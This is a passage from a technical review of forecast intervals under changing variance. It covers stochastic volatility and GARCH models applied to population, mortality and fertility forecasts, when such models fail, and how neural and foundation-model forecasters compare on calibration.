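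This matters more for some intervals than for others. The table gives the half-widths of one-month-ahead forecast intervals when errors are normal with a usual standard deviation of 1 and an outlier multiplies that standard deviation by a random number between 2 and 20.

| Chance of an outlier each month | 90% half-width | 99% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 2.58 |
| 1% | 1.68 | 2.98 |
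| 1 in 48 (once every four years) | 1.73 | 6.5 |

Allowing for outliers barely widens the 90% interval, so a forecaster who publishes only that interval loses little by allowing for them. But the 99% interval more than doubles in width when the assumed chance of an outlier rises from 1% to about 2%, and several decades of monthly data are not enough to reliably tell those two rates apart.

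## How much has it improved intervals for population series?

Population forecasts often run for 25 years or more, so demographers have few completed forecasts to check, and many of those had no interval with a stated probability. Abel, Bijak and Raymer noted in *A comparison of official population projections with Bayesian time series forecasts* (2010) that nearly all national statistical offices still published high and low variants without saying how likely they were. Much of the evidence on changing variance in demography therefore compares model fit or interval width, and only a few studies measure coverage.

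### Population growth in England and Wales

Abel and colleagues (2013) compared 27 models, which combined nine equations for the yearly change in the growth rate with three treatments of the variance. The simplest equation predicted no change in the growth rate, and the other eight were autoregressions with one to eight lags. The variance either stayed constant, followed an SV process with a long-run level, or changed only in rare random shifts.

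With data from 1841 to 2007, the simplest equation with SV had a posterior probability of 0.828. SV with one lag had 0.126, and SV models with more lags had nearly all of the rest. The constant-variance and variance-shift models all had probabilities of essentially zero. The data therefore strongly favour a changing variance. They are weaker evidence about the number of lags, because the prior for each lag coefficient was wide enough to penalise every extra lag. Its standard deviation was 1, while most of the estimates were below 0.16 in size.

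How the variance was modelled greatly affected the width of the forecast intervals. For the simplest equation, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the growth rate in 2032 was 2.8 percentage points with constant variance, 2.3 with stochastic volatility and 1.0 with variance shifts.

The growth rate in 2032 is the latest growth rate plus all the yearly changes in between, so the errors accumulate. If each change has a standard deviation of 0.0022, 25 of them have a combined standard deviation of 0.0022 × √25 = 0.011, which gives a range of 0.028. A range of 0.010 would need a standard deviation of only about 0.0008 a year. The constant-variance model in effect extended the average variability of 1841–2007, a period that included two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, into the future, while the variance-shift model mostly extended the lower variability of recent decades.

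The SV model started from the same low volatility but forecast a return toward the long-run level. Its estimated persistence was about 0.92 a year, so half of any departure from the long-run level of log-volatility disappears in eight years and almost 90% in 25. The estimated volatility of volatility was high, at 0.67, so a typical shock would raise the standard deviation by 40% or cut it by 29% within a year. In the variance-shift model, the estimated chance of a shift was 3.4% a year, which leaves a 42% chance of no shift in 25 years. A shift is as likely to lower the variance as to raise it.

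These ranges are harder to compare for two reasons. First, adding lags narrowed the constant-variance intervals considerably, so 0.028 comes from the widest of the constant-variance models. Second, a range between the 10th and 90th percentiles leaves out the extremes. An estimated shift of ordinary size would multiply or divide the standard deviation by 3.7. Under the formula given earlier for this model, the expected variance almost doubles every year, entirely because of rare, very large upward shifts. Someone planning for a 1-in-100 outcome could therefore rank the three models differently.

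The forecast averaged over all 27 models had a median of 62.9 million for the population in 2032, with an 80% interval from 55.2 to 71.6 million. This interval was 1.8 times as wide as the 60% interval, compared with 1.5 times for a normal distribution, so the forecast had fat tails. When Abel and colleagues dropped the stochastic volatility models, the median hardly changed but the tails became much thinner.

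### Why a less probable model looked better calibrated

Abel and colleagues also refitted the models to data ending in 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975, and compared each forecast with the next 25 years of data. Adding up the models' posterior probabilities by type of variance shows when the data began to support SV.

| Data up to | Constant variance | SV | Variance shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 14% | 35% | 51% |
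| 1925 | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| 1950 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1975 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In 1900 the variance-shift models performed better as a group. Stochastic volatility overtook them during the next 25 years, which included the First World War and the influenza pandemic.

The forecast made in 1900 had intervals that were too narrow, and several later growth rates fell in its tails, because growth had been much less volatile before 1900 than in the decades that followed. The forecasts from 1925 and 1950 were much wider. By 1975 growth had become less volatile, but the intervals, which came almost entirely from SV models, were still wide. All the growth rates of the next 25 years fell between the 30th and 70th percentiles, a range that should contain only 40% of outcomes. The variance-shift models gave narrower intervals from 1975, and Abel and colleagues judged them better calibrated.

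This result is less contradictory than it seems. A model's posterior probability depends on its marginal likelihood, and so on its log scores one year ahead, which were good for SV because it handled the wars and the pandemic. The width of a 25-year interval depends on whether the variance returns to its old average after a long calm spell, and one-year forecasts contain little information about that. Abel and colleagues also point out that the variance-shift models have about twice as many unobserved quantities as the SV models, which lowers the variance-shift models' probability unless the data clearly show sudden shifts.

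However, the test from 1975 is weak evidence for variance shifts. It is a single forecast, and its 25 growth rates come from one path, so they are far from independent. The starting date also favoured the variance-shift models because the calm continued after 1975. In the forecasts starting in 1925 and 1950, their intervals were wider than those of the SV models because they projected the high variance of the recent past forward. A forecaster who chose them for their performance after 1975 would be assuming that calm periods continue.

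Averaging over 27 models did not remove this problem, because more than 99.9% of the weight went to models that share one assumption about the long-run behaviour of the variance. For a long-range forecast, publishing the SV and variance-shift intervals side by side would be more informative, because the difference between 0.023 and 0.010 shows how much remains uncertain given the data.

### Death rates: variance by age and over time

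Total population hides differences between age groups, which matter a great deal for pensions and life insurance. The standard model for death rates is the Lee-Carter model, published in 1992. For age group x in year t, it is

log(death rate) = a_x + b_x K_t + ε_xt

K_t = K_{t−1} + θ + ω_t

Here a_x is the average level for the age group, and K_t is a mortality trend shared by all ages. The coefficient b_x measures how strongly the age group responds to the trend. The trend is a random walk that moves by θ per year on average, usually downwards.

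The model has two kinds of error, and either can have a changing variance. If s_x² is the variance of ε for age group x and v_t is the variance of the trend shock ω_t, the variance of the forecast error n years ahead is

b_x² (v_{T+1} + … + v_{T+n}) + s_x²

when the parameters and the current trend are known. The trend shocks accumulate, while the age-specific error counts only once.

*A unified approach to mortality modelling using state-space framework* (Fung, Peters and Shevchenko, 2016) fitted this model to the death rates of Danish men in 21 age groups from 1835 to 2010. In the constant-variance version, s² was 0.023 and v was 0.13. For infants, b_x was 0.2, so the trend accounts for 18% of the error variance one year ahead (0.0052 out of 0.0282) and 87% thirty years ahead. Variance by age therefore matters most for short forecasts of infant mortality, and volatility in the trend matters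 most for long ones. At the oldest ages, b_x was close to zero, so the age-specific error dominates even at long horizons.

Fung and colleagues compared four versions of the model, including one that gave each age group its own error variance, one that put SV in the trend, and one that did both. They measured fit with the deviance information criterion, where lower values are better.

| Model | 1835–2010 | 1835–1990 | 1950–1990 |
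|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −3,219 | −3,088 | −1,567 |
| Variance by age | −4,469 | −4,270 | −1,794 |
| SV in the trend | −3,251 | −3,110 | −1,560 |
| Both | −4,518 | −4,327 | −1,794 |

Letting the error variance differ by age improved the fit criterion by 1,250 points over the full period, while SV alone improved it by 32. In the calm years from 1950 to 1990, SV alone made the criterion slightly worse, and adding SV to a model whose variance already differed by age made practically no difference.

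These figures probably understate what SV contributes to a forecast. Fung and colleagues calculated the criterion from the fit of the death rates given the estimated trend. It therefore measures how well a model describes the age-specific errors, but not how well it predicted the next movement in the trend, which is what SV affects. A one-step log score for the death rates would have measured both.

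The forecasts for 2011–2040 had very similar means in all versions and differed mainly in their intervals. Letting the variance differ by age made the intervals much wider for children and for men over 95, and narrower for men aged 35–39. These differences largely cancelled out for life expectancy at birth, which combines all ages, but not for life expectancy at 65 and 85, where the intervals became narrower. Looking only at life expectancy at birth could therefore miss an effect that matters to an insurer selling pensions.

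SV in the trend widened most of the forecast intervals starting in 2010 but tended to narrow those starting in 1990. The trend's estimated volatility had fallen for several decades before 1990 and then started to rise, so it was below the constant-variance estimate in 1990 and above it in 2010.

The rise in estimated volatility after 1990 may reflect a change in trend, since Danish death rates began to fall faster at about that time. In a model with a fixed θ, a faster decline appears as a series of shocks in the same direction, and an SV model can account for these by raising the variance. The interval then widens in both directions, although the faster decline is only evidence that its centre should be lower. Fung and colleagues suggest treating a rise in estimated volatility as a warning that the trend may be changing.

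In another test, Fung and colleagues fitted the models only to 1950–1990, and later death rates in some middle age groups fell below the 95% intervals however the models treated the variance, which shows how much the centre of the intervals mattered. Starting the data in 1835 gave clearly better forecasts. They judged this from charts and did not report coverage rates, so their study shows that changing variance alters mortality intervals but does not measure how much it improves them.

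*Multi-dimensional Mortality* (Samuel Clark, 2026, not the economist Clark cited earlier) does report coverage. It forecasts life tables for the populations in the Human Mortality Database from six starting dates, up to 15 years ahead. The 95% intervals contained 93.7% of outcomes, and the error in life expectancy was 17% smaller than with Lee-Carter. The method bases interval widths on the errors of earlier test forecasts and treats years of war and pandemic separately. The coverage therefore probably describes ordinary years, when SV has least to add.

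### Variance from counting deaths

Some of the variation by age arises because the original Lee-Carter method fits the logarithms of the death rates by least squares, which treats them as equally reliable at every age. Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and Forster (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of mortality rates using latent Gaussian models*, consider it more justifiable to model the number of deaths with a Poisson distribution, an approach that Brouhns and colleagues introduced in 2002.

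The random variation in a log death rate has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√D for a group with D expected deaths. Suppose better medicine reduces yearly deaths in a group of children from 400 to 25. The standard deviation then rises from about 5% to 20%, even though the children's underlying risk of death has not become more volatile. The Poisson model produces this increase automatically for any age and population size.

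A single variance for each age group cannot follow the increase, because it stays the same over time. An SV model could follow it, but the increase would have to be estimated from past errors even though the death counts already show it. The model would also treat the change as random and possibly temporary. In large populations, however, counting variation is small, and most of the uncertainty comes from wars, epidemics and changes in the trend. The plain Poisson model leaves these out unless the trend or an additional error term allows for them.

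### Fertility and ARCH in the Nordic countries

The total fertility rate, the usual measure of fertility, is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years with the birth rates of a given year. In industrialised countries the rate tends to drift without returning to a fixed level, so the intervals from time-series models can become extremely wide.

In *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, a collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein (2004), Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham used ARCH models to calculate intervals for Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark up to 2050. For the first five to ten years, they compared the expected errors with the actual errors of official forecasts made since 1969. For longer horizons, they compared them with the errors of naive forecasts, which assume that fertility will stay at its latest level.

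ARCH can change the first of these comparisons a lot but the second only a little. Suppose the yearly changes in fertility have a long-run variance of 1, next year's variance is 4, and half of the excess disappears each year. Over five years the expected variances add up to 10.8 instead of 5, so the interval is about 47% wider than usual. Over fifty years they add up to 56 instead of 50, so the interval is only 6% wider.

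Judgement has had a larger effect on long-range fertility intervals. Keilman and Pham describe a Dutch forecast whose time-series model gave a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman in 2050. After analysing first, second and later births separately, the forecasters replaced it with 1.1 to 2.3, which is 45% narrower. Other forecasters imposed outer limits, such as zero and four children. When experts adjust an interval this much, its eventual coverage is a poor test of the underlying variance model.

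### How the United Nations sets the variance of fertility

The United Nations (UN) forecasts fertility for all countries with a Bayesian model that Alkema and colleagues published in 2011. The model divides a country's history into a phase of high fertility, a transition to low fertility and a phase after the transition. During the transition, the change in fertility over each five-year period is an expected decline plus a random error. The expected decline depends on the country and its current fertility. After the transition, fertility moves towards a long-run level that can differ between countries.

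The size of the errors during the transition also depends on the level of fertility, f. Their standard deviation is highest at some level S and declines in a straight line on either side:

- s₀ − a(f − S) if f is above S
- s₀ − b(S − f) if f is below S

For periods before 1975, the model multiplies this standard deviation by a further constant, because errors were larger then. The data determine S, s₀, the two slopes and the constant, which are the same for all countries.

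The error variance therefore changes over time but has no shocks of its own. As a simulated path moves down from S, its errors become smaller. An unexpected swing in a country's fertility affects its later intervals only by moving the level, and does not raise the model's estimate of the country's volatility. Having no separate variance shocks makes the model much easier to estimate than SV, which helps because five-yearly data since 1950 provide just 13 observations per country.

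The constant for the years before 1975 doesn't apply to any future period. It is meant to keep the early errors from inflating the later variance. If the constant were 1.5, an early error would have 1/1.5², or 44%, of the weight of a later one in the fit.

### Uncertain data about the past

The UN model treated past fertility as known, although only about 80 of the world's roughly 200 countries have long-established, reliable birth registers. The others depend partly on surveys and censuses. Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, extended the model to include the bias and measurement error of each data source.

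They fitted both versions to data up to 2005 and forecast the next two five-year periods for 201 countries.

| Measure | Past fertility treated as known | Past fertility uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (children per woman) | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The point forecasts improved by only 3%, while the share of outcomes outside the 95% intervals fell from 13.3% to 5.5%. SV often produces this pattern in economic forecasts, but Liu and Raftery produced it by adding uncertainty about the level from which the forecast starts, without changing how the size of future shocks varies.

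Ignoring uncertainty about the current fertility level makes intervals too narrow mainly at short horizons, whereas underestimating the variance of future shocks makes them too narrow at long horizons too. Suppose the current level has a standard error of 0.4 and fertility then follows a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 per five-year period. A 95% interval that ignores the uncertainty about the current level contains only 76% of outcomes one period ahead. Ten periods ahead it contains 93%, because the accumulated shocks are by then much larger than the initial error.

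Better surveys can reduce measurement error but not the shocks to fertility itself, and a forecaster who confuses the two may get the variance model wrong. In Nigeria, errors in the best source, the direct estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys, had a standard deviation of about 0.38 children. Two independent estimates of this quality would typically differ by about 0.54 children even if fertility had not changed. If an SV model were fitted directly to such data, a change of survey could appear as a rise in volatility.

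Some of the improvement may come from revisions to the data. The UN has refined its estimates of past fertility as more data became available, and Liu and Raftery deliberately used the 2008 estimates as their reference for the years before 2005. A forecast could miss because the UN had since revised the starting level, even if fertility then changed as expected. Users of official figures face the same risk, so the interval should account for it, but a miss of this kind is not evidence that the shocks were larger than the model assumed.

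### Low coverage in one group of countries

A more recent comparison shows how an average over countries can hide poor intervals. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested the UN model against a neural network called NeuralTFR, using 15-year forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006 for 144 countries and territories. Averaged over all of them, both models' coverage was close to the stated level.

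The UN model did much worse for populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman. Its 80% intervals for this group contained only about 63% of outcomes 11 to 15 years ahead. Over the whole 15 years, 19.6% of outcomes fell below the intervals, almost twice the expected 10%.

Low coverage alone does not show whether the variance was too small. With normal errors, coverage of 63% could result either from a standard deviation 30% too low or from a correct standard deviation and a centre 0.9 standard deviations too high. The excess of outcomes below the intervals suggests that the centre was a large part of the problem. In the historical data, fertility tended to fall over the next 15 years if it started above about 1.5, whereas the UN model predicted a fall only if it started above about 1.66. For populations that started between these levels, the model on average forecast that fertility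 would recover or stay level, but it declined.

The intervals were also narrower than those of NeuralTFR, which may have contributed. Even so, NeuralTFR had no clear advantage on the interval score for this group. At the 80% level it scored 0.058 better, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.139, and at the 95% level it scored slightly worse. The clearest gains came in populations with at least 2.1 children per woman. The confidence intervals for all these differences are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if countries were independent, and neighbouring countries often experience the same fall in fertility.

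Liu and Raftery found coverage of only 86.7% for the UN model's 95% intervals, while Ciganda and colleagues found nearly the right coverage overall. The difference may come from the data. Ciganda and colleagues fitted the model to annual series built from the reported estimates, rather than to the UN's smoothed history. Reported estimates contain more noise, and if they are treated as exact, that noise is counted as shocks and widens the model's intervals. If so, two errors partly offset each other, and the average coverage overstates how well the model works.

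### Migration

Changing variance should matter for migration, because wars, changes in the law and economic crises can alter the number of migrants within a year. Abel and colleagues cite only two earlier uses of models with changing variance in demography: Keilman and Pham's study of fertility, and Jakub Bijak's 2010 book on forecasting international migration in Europe. Their own series bears on migration only indirectly, because it measures total population growth in England and Wales. Net immigration contributed to recent growth, but a model of the total cannot separate the volatility of migration from that of births and deaths.

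Abel and colleagues proposed modelling births, deaths and migration as separate series in a Bayesian VAR, which they expected to reduce forecast uncertainty. Separate series would also let the variance of migration rise while that of deaths stayed low. A study would have to score migration intervals separately to show that SV improves them, because errors in births and deaths can hide or offset errors in migration when only the total population is checked.

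## When does modelling changing variance bring no gain, or do harm?

Modelling the variance improves an interval only if the forecaster can estimate in advance how volatile the forecast period will be. Even then, the estimate adds some error, because a model that follows changes in volatility also follows some of the noise.

### How quickly today's volatility loses its value

In a stationary stochastic volatility (SV) model, the gap between log-volatility and its long-run level is multiplied by ψ each period, where ψ is less than one in size. With a quarterly ψ of 0.95, 81% of the gap remains after one year, 36% after five years and 13% after ten. If the standard deviation of the errors is now twice its usual size, its median will be 1.76 times the usual size in one year, 1.28 times in five years and 1.09 times in ten.

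The value of this information fades even faster, because it depends on the square of the share that remains. Today's log-volatility explains 66% of the variation in log-volatility a year ahead, 13% five years ahead and less than 2% ten years ahead. With τ = 0.2, knowing today's log-volatility improves the log score for a single quarter by roughly 0.07 one year ahead and roughly 0.01 five years ahead, and estimation error can easily cancel the smaller gain.

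Christoffersen and Diebold (2000), in *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, found that the ability to forecast volatility in financial markets disappears within weeks. They avoided assuming a GARCH or SV model because such a model fixes the pattern of decay in advance. Instead, they issued the same interval in every period and checked whether the misses clustered, which would indicate that volatility is forecastable.

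Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, applied the test to 6,327 daily values of a Dow Jones share index. They used returns over 1 to 20 trading days and an interval of two standard deviations either side of zero. Misses clearly clustered for returns over up to a week. Results were mixed at two to three weeks, and misses showed no sign of clustering beyond three weeks. Results were similar for shares, currencies and bonds in four countries, with clustering limited to roughly ten trading days.

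The evidence at the longer horizons is limited. The index data contain only 316 separate 20-day returns, so if 5% fall outside the interval, the test has about 16 misses. The test also does not account for the size of each miss. The limit of ten trading days does not apply to economic series, whose volatility can stay low for two decades, as it did in the Great Moderation.

When forecasting decades ahead, how the centre is modelled can matter far more than how the variance is modelled. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, forecast averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years for 136 annual series. All their time-series models had constant variance. For series that tend to return to a stable level, 68% intervals from a first-order autoregression had a median coverage of 70% at 10 years, 66% at 25 and 54% at 50. For highly persistent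 series such as interest rates, median coverage at 10 years was 70% for a random walk but 13% for a model that treated each year as an independent draw around a fixed mean.

Lunsford and West did not test SV, which might have done better. The coverage rates also varied widely around the medians they report. At 25 years, a quarter of the autoregression's coverage rates were below 53% and a quarter were above 78%. Each series has at most four non-overlapping 25-year periods, so much of this spread may be due to chance.

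### Random-walk volatility over long horizons

As shown earlier, random-walk log-volatility multiplies the expected variance by exp(nτ²/2) over n periods. This is harmless in a two-year forecast from quarterly data, but annual population data can have much larger volatility shocks. In Abel and colleagues' model for England and Wales, which was stationary with a persistence of about 0.92, τ² was about 0.45 a year. The table shows how the error in a single year, 25 years ahead, would change if log-volatility followed a random walk instead. The current variance is 1, which is also the stationary model's long-run level.

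| Log-volatility | Expected variance | 90% half-width | 99% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Stationary, ψ = 0.92 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Random walk | about 280 | 6.5 | 44 |

Modelling log-volatility as a random walk makes the 90% interval four times as wide as constant variance does, and the 99% interval 17 times as wide. Nothing in the data supports a 99% interval this wide. The width comes from letting log-volatility drift for 25 years without mean reversion.

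A stationary model prevents this, but the forecaster then has to estimate the long-run level and the speed of return to it. With quarterly data and τ² = 0.035, raising ψ from 0.95 to 0.99 doubles the long-run expected variance. A departure from the long-run level takes 14 quarters to halve when ψ is 0.95 and 69 quarters when it is 0.99. Fifty years of data contain fewer than three of the longer half-lives, so the forecaster can hardly tell the two values of ψ apart.

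The long-run level, μ, can cause a similar problem. According to *Modeling Univariate and Multivariate Stochastic Volatility in R with stochvol and factorstochvol* (2019), the prior on μ usually has little effect on the estimates unless it is tight. Long-range forecasts are more sensitive, because their variance converges to a level that depends on μ. If that level reflects a more volatile period that has ended, the intervals will be too wide, as they were for England and Wales after 1975.

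Stationarity also can't correct intervals that are too narrow for other reasons, which is why it helped so little in Diebold and colleagues' two-year forecasts.

### Annual data and short samples

Adding up data over longer periods weakens volatility clustering. Christoffersen and colleagues explain a result that Drost and Nijman published in 1993, building on work by Diebold in 1988. If daily returns follow a GARCH(1,1) model, returns over h days follow one too, but with persistence

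α(h) + β(h) = (α + β)^h

As the period length h grows, both GARCH coefficients tend to zero and the conditional variance becomes constant. With daily coefficients α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the persistence from one 90-day period to the next is only 1%.

Many risk managers convert a one-day standard deviation to a horizon of h days by multiplying it by √h. This is correct on average but greatly exaggerates the changes in volatility over time. Suppose tomorrow's variance is twice its long-run level. Multiplying by √90 makes the 90-day standard deviation 41% higher than usual. The correct figure is 10%, because most of the excess variance disappears during the 90 days.

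The same arithmetic applies to economic data, where a monthly persistence of 0.95 becomes 0.54 a year and a quarterly persistence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Annual data also provide only a quarter as many errors as quarterly data over the same period, and each error is about equally informative about volatility. A forecaster who needs annual intervals can therefore do better by fitting the model to quarterly data and adding up the simulated quarters.

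Annual data can still show slow or very large changes in variance, as they did for England and Wales over a period that included two world wars. A shorter or calmer sample may show no such changes. For Danish death rates from 1950 to 1990, adding SV did not improve the fit.

### What SV costs when the variance is constant

When Chan simulated data with constant variance, the marginal likelihood was almost always highest for the correct, constant-variance model. The common volatility model usually came closest to that model's likelihood because it adds only one log-volatility.

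Another of Chan's simulations suggests that unnecessary flexibility does less harm than missing structure. When the true model had three volatility factors, fitting four reduced the marginal likelihood much less than fitting two. These experiments tested whether the marginal likelihood identifies the right model, not how much worse the intervals become if a forecaster uses SV when it isn't needed.

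We can roughly calculate how much accuracy is lost by modelling changing variance when the variance is constant. Suppose the forecaster uses random-walk SV with τ fixed at 0.2. If we again treat each error as a measurement of log-volatility with a noise variance of 2, the model gives so much weight to recent errors that its estimate is only as precise as one from the last 14 errors. A 90% interval based on that estimate contains about 89% of outcomes, and its interval score is about 5% worse than with the true variance. With τ = 0.05 the loss is about 1%, close to the 0.7% loss from estimating a constant variance from 100 errors.

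These losses are small compared with the 28% loss from ignoring changes in variance in the earlier two-variance example. But they recur in every period and for every series in a large model, and they barely show up in average coverage.

### Priors that shrink SV towards constant variance

A suitable prior can reduce the cost by pulling τ towards zero unless the data clearly support changing variance. Huber, Pfarrhofer and Piribauer (2020), in *A multi-country dynamic factor model with stochastic volatility*, needed such a prior because they had more than 40 log-volatilities to estimate from 88 quarters of output and inflation data for ten euro area countries. For the i-th log-volatility in a group, their prior is

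τ_i ~ N(0, B_i), B_i ~ Gamma(0.1, 0.05ξ)

As in the prior of Kastner and Frühwirth-Schnatter, the sign of τ_i does not matter. All series in the group share the parameter ξ, and a high value shrinks every τ_i towards zero. Each series also has its own B_i, whose distribution has a long upper tail, so τ_i can stay away from zero for a series with clear changes in volatility.

Their model produced better point and density forecasts of inflation than simpler alternatives. The alternatives also differed in how they measured the output gap, or left it out, so the comparison does not show how much the prior contributed.

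In *Dynamic shrinkage in time-varying parameter stochastic volatility in mean models* (2020), several shrinkage priors made little difference to estimated volatility in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the euro area, estimated volatility changed rapidly throughout without shrinkage, and every prior removed most of that movement except around the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The paper's volatility charts cannot show which estimate is right, because a prior that removes noise can also remove small real changes. Choosing between the estimates would require out-of-sample scores.

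A forecaster can also test for constant variance directly. *Fast and Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Structural Vector Autoregressions* (2024) uses a version of SV in which the volatility of volatility is a regression coefficient, and tests whether that coefficient is zero. If the posterior density at zero is higher than the prior density there, the data support constant variance.

### When a wrong centre looks like volatility

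A variance model treats all forecast errors as noise, so a shift in the mean may show up as a rise in estimated volatility. Suppose average growth falls from 3% to 1%, the standard deviation of the shocks stays at 1 point, and the model continues to forecast 3%. Its errors now average −2 points, and their mean square is 1² + 2² = 5. An SV model will gradually raise its variance estimate towards 5.

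| 90% interval | Range | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old centre, variance 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 36% | 15.3 |
| Old centre, variance 5 | −0.7 to 6.7 | 95% | 7.7 |
| New centre, variance 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 90% | 4.1 |

SV halves the interval score, so it would look successful in a comparison with constant variance. But correcting the interval's centre nearly halves the score again, and SV can delay that correction. After 100 quarters at the old mean and 20 at the new mean of 1%, an unweighted average estimates growth at 2.67%. If the model assigns the last 20 quarters a variance of 5, they get one-fifth of the usual weight, and the estimate rises to 2.92%, further from the true mean.

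Omitted variables can have the same effect. Suppose a government announces a sales tax increase that will raise prices next quarter. A model that omits the tax will make a large inflation error and then widen its intervals, even though the tax is no reason to expect later inflation to be more uncertain. An omitted variable belongs in the central forecast if forecasters can know it in advance; otherwise its fluctuations are genuinely part of the error variance.

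Changes in measurement can also look like changes in the economy. If shocks and measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and better surveys halve the measurement error, the standard deviation of the total falls by 21%. The most recent figures may also be less accurate than older ones that the statistical agency has revised. A model fitted to such data may show a recent rise in volatility that disappears after the next revision.

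### Late reactions at turning points

Even when the variance has changed, the estimate takes time to adjust. For example, the discounting method with δ = 0.9 replaces only a tenth of its variance estimate with the latest squared error each quarter. The table shows the resulting error in the interval's width, calculated from the average variance estimate.

| Change in the true standard deviation | After one year | After two years |
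|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 29% too narrow | 18% too narrow |
| Halves | 72% too wide | 51% too wide |

A lower δ makes the variance estimate react faster but also makes it noisier in quiet times. If turbulent spells last only two or three quarters, intervals can be too narrow during each spell and too wide just after it, and a constant variance may do better. Ordinary SV showed an extreme form of this problem after April 2020, when its intervals stayed wide for months.

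### Checking residuals before and after fitting

The forecaster first checks the centre of the forecasts by fitting a constant-variance model and looking at the signs of its errors. If only the variance changes, positive and negative errors remain equally likely, so the probability of eight negative errors in a row is about 0.4%. In the growth example, where the centre is two standard deviations too high, the probability is 83%. If the errors keep the same sign for long runs, the forecaster should let the mean shift, or add the missing variable, before modelling the variance.

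The next step is to check whether large errors follow large errors, usually by calculating the correlation between successive squared errors. This test can easily miss real changes in variance in a short sample. In an SV model with ψ = 0.95 and τ = 0.2, the true correlation is only about 0.14. With 100 observations, chance can produce correlations between about −0.2 and 0.2, so a forecaster would need over 200 quarterly observations for 0.14 to stand out. Testing several lags together helps, because the correlation fades slowly. Even so, a null result from thirty annual observations is very weak evidence about whether the variance changes.

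After fitting a variance model, the forecaster divides each error by its estimated standard deviation. These standardised errors should have a variance of 1 and no clusters of large values. *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* (2019) makes this check for the daily euro–dollar exchange rate. With constant variance, the standardised errors were clearly dependent. GARCH greatly reduced the dependence but left heavy tails, while SV practically eliminated the dependence.

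This comparison favours SV for a reason unrelated to forecasting. GARCH estimates each day's variance from earlier data only, whereas an SV model fitted to the whole sample also uses that day's own error and later ones. In the earlier example of an error of 3 after a calm spell, including that error raised the SV estimate of the variance by about 60%. The standardised error is then 2.4 instead of 3, which makes the error look less extreme than it was relative to the forecast. A fair check divides each error by the standard deviation forecast the day before, or uses the probability integral transforms of one-step forecasts.

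## Can neural forecasters or recalibration replace an explicit variance model?

GARCH and SV models use an equation to describe how the error variance changes over time. A neural network can instead learn from data how wide each interval should be, and recalibration can widen or narrow any model's intervals in response to its past errors.

### Networks that output a scale or quantiles

DeepAR, which Amazon researchers introduced in 2017, is an early example of a network that outputs a scale. It reads a series one period at a time and summarises the past in a set of numbers called its state. It uses the state to calculate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for the next value, or the parameters of a count distribution for data such as sales. One network is trained on many related series at once by maximising the log score.

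GARCH works similarly, with a single number, the current variance, as its state. Its formula for updating that number is fixed in advance, whereas DeepAR learns its own and can also use inputs such as the day of the week. If large errors tend to cluster in the training data, or tend to occur in December, raising the predicted standard deviation at those times improves the log score. As explained earlier, training the mean and the scale together can also harm the mean.

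Other networks output quantiles directly and assume no particular distribution. They are trained to minimise the pinball loss. For the quantile at level τ, this loss is τ per unit of distance when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ per unit when it is below. At the 90% level, an outcome two units above the forecast gives a loss of 1.8 and one two units below gives 0.2, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. Adding the losses for the 10% and 90% quantiles and multiplying by 10 gives the interval score of the 80% interval, so training on the sum of these two losses is the same as training on that score.

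A network that outputs each quantile separately can raise the upper end of an interval after a large error without moving the lower end. But the quantiles can cross, and many networks provide only the levels from 10% to 90%, so their widest interval is 80%. A forecaster who needs a 99% interval has to extrapolate.

### Foundation models

*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat et al., 2026) defines a time-series foundation model as one trained on series from several fields that can forecast a new series without further fitting. Its parameters stay fixed, so its only information specific to the new series is the context, the recent values the forecaster supplies. Its forecast interval widens when the context resembles histories that preceded large errors in training.

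Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a small foundation model for US economic data, which shows how this can work. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, some of which switch at random between low and high volatility. The pinball loss on those series is lower if the quantiles spread out after large recent movements. In simplified form, the model updates its state H_t with the latest data x_t as follows:

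H_t = A(x_t)H_{t−1} + B(x_t)x_t

Because A and B depend on the data, the update can include squared terms. If x_t is the latest error, setting A to a constant β and B to αx_t gives H_t = βH_{t−1} + αx_t², which is GARCH without its constant term. The general form can therefore reproduce volatility clustering, but whether it does depends on training.

### Are the learned intervals calibrated?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five foundation models with two models fitted to the data at hand: ARIMA, a linear model with constant error variance, and N-BEATS, a neural network. The models forecast up to 64 steps ahead on six real datasets and some artificial ones. The table gives each model's calibration error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and actual share of outcomes below each of nine quantiles.

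| Data | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose, every five minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Reported crime, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |
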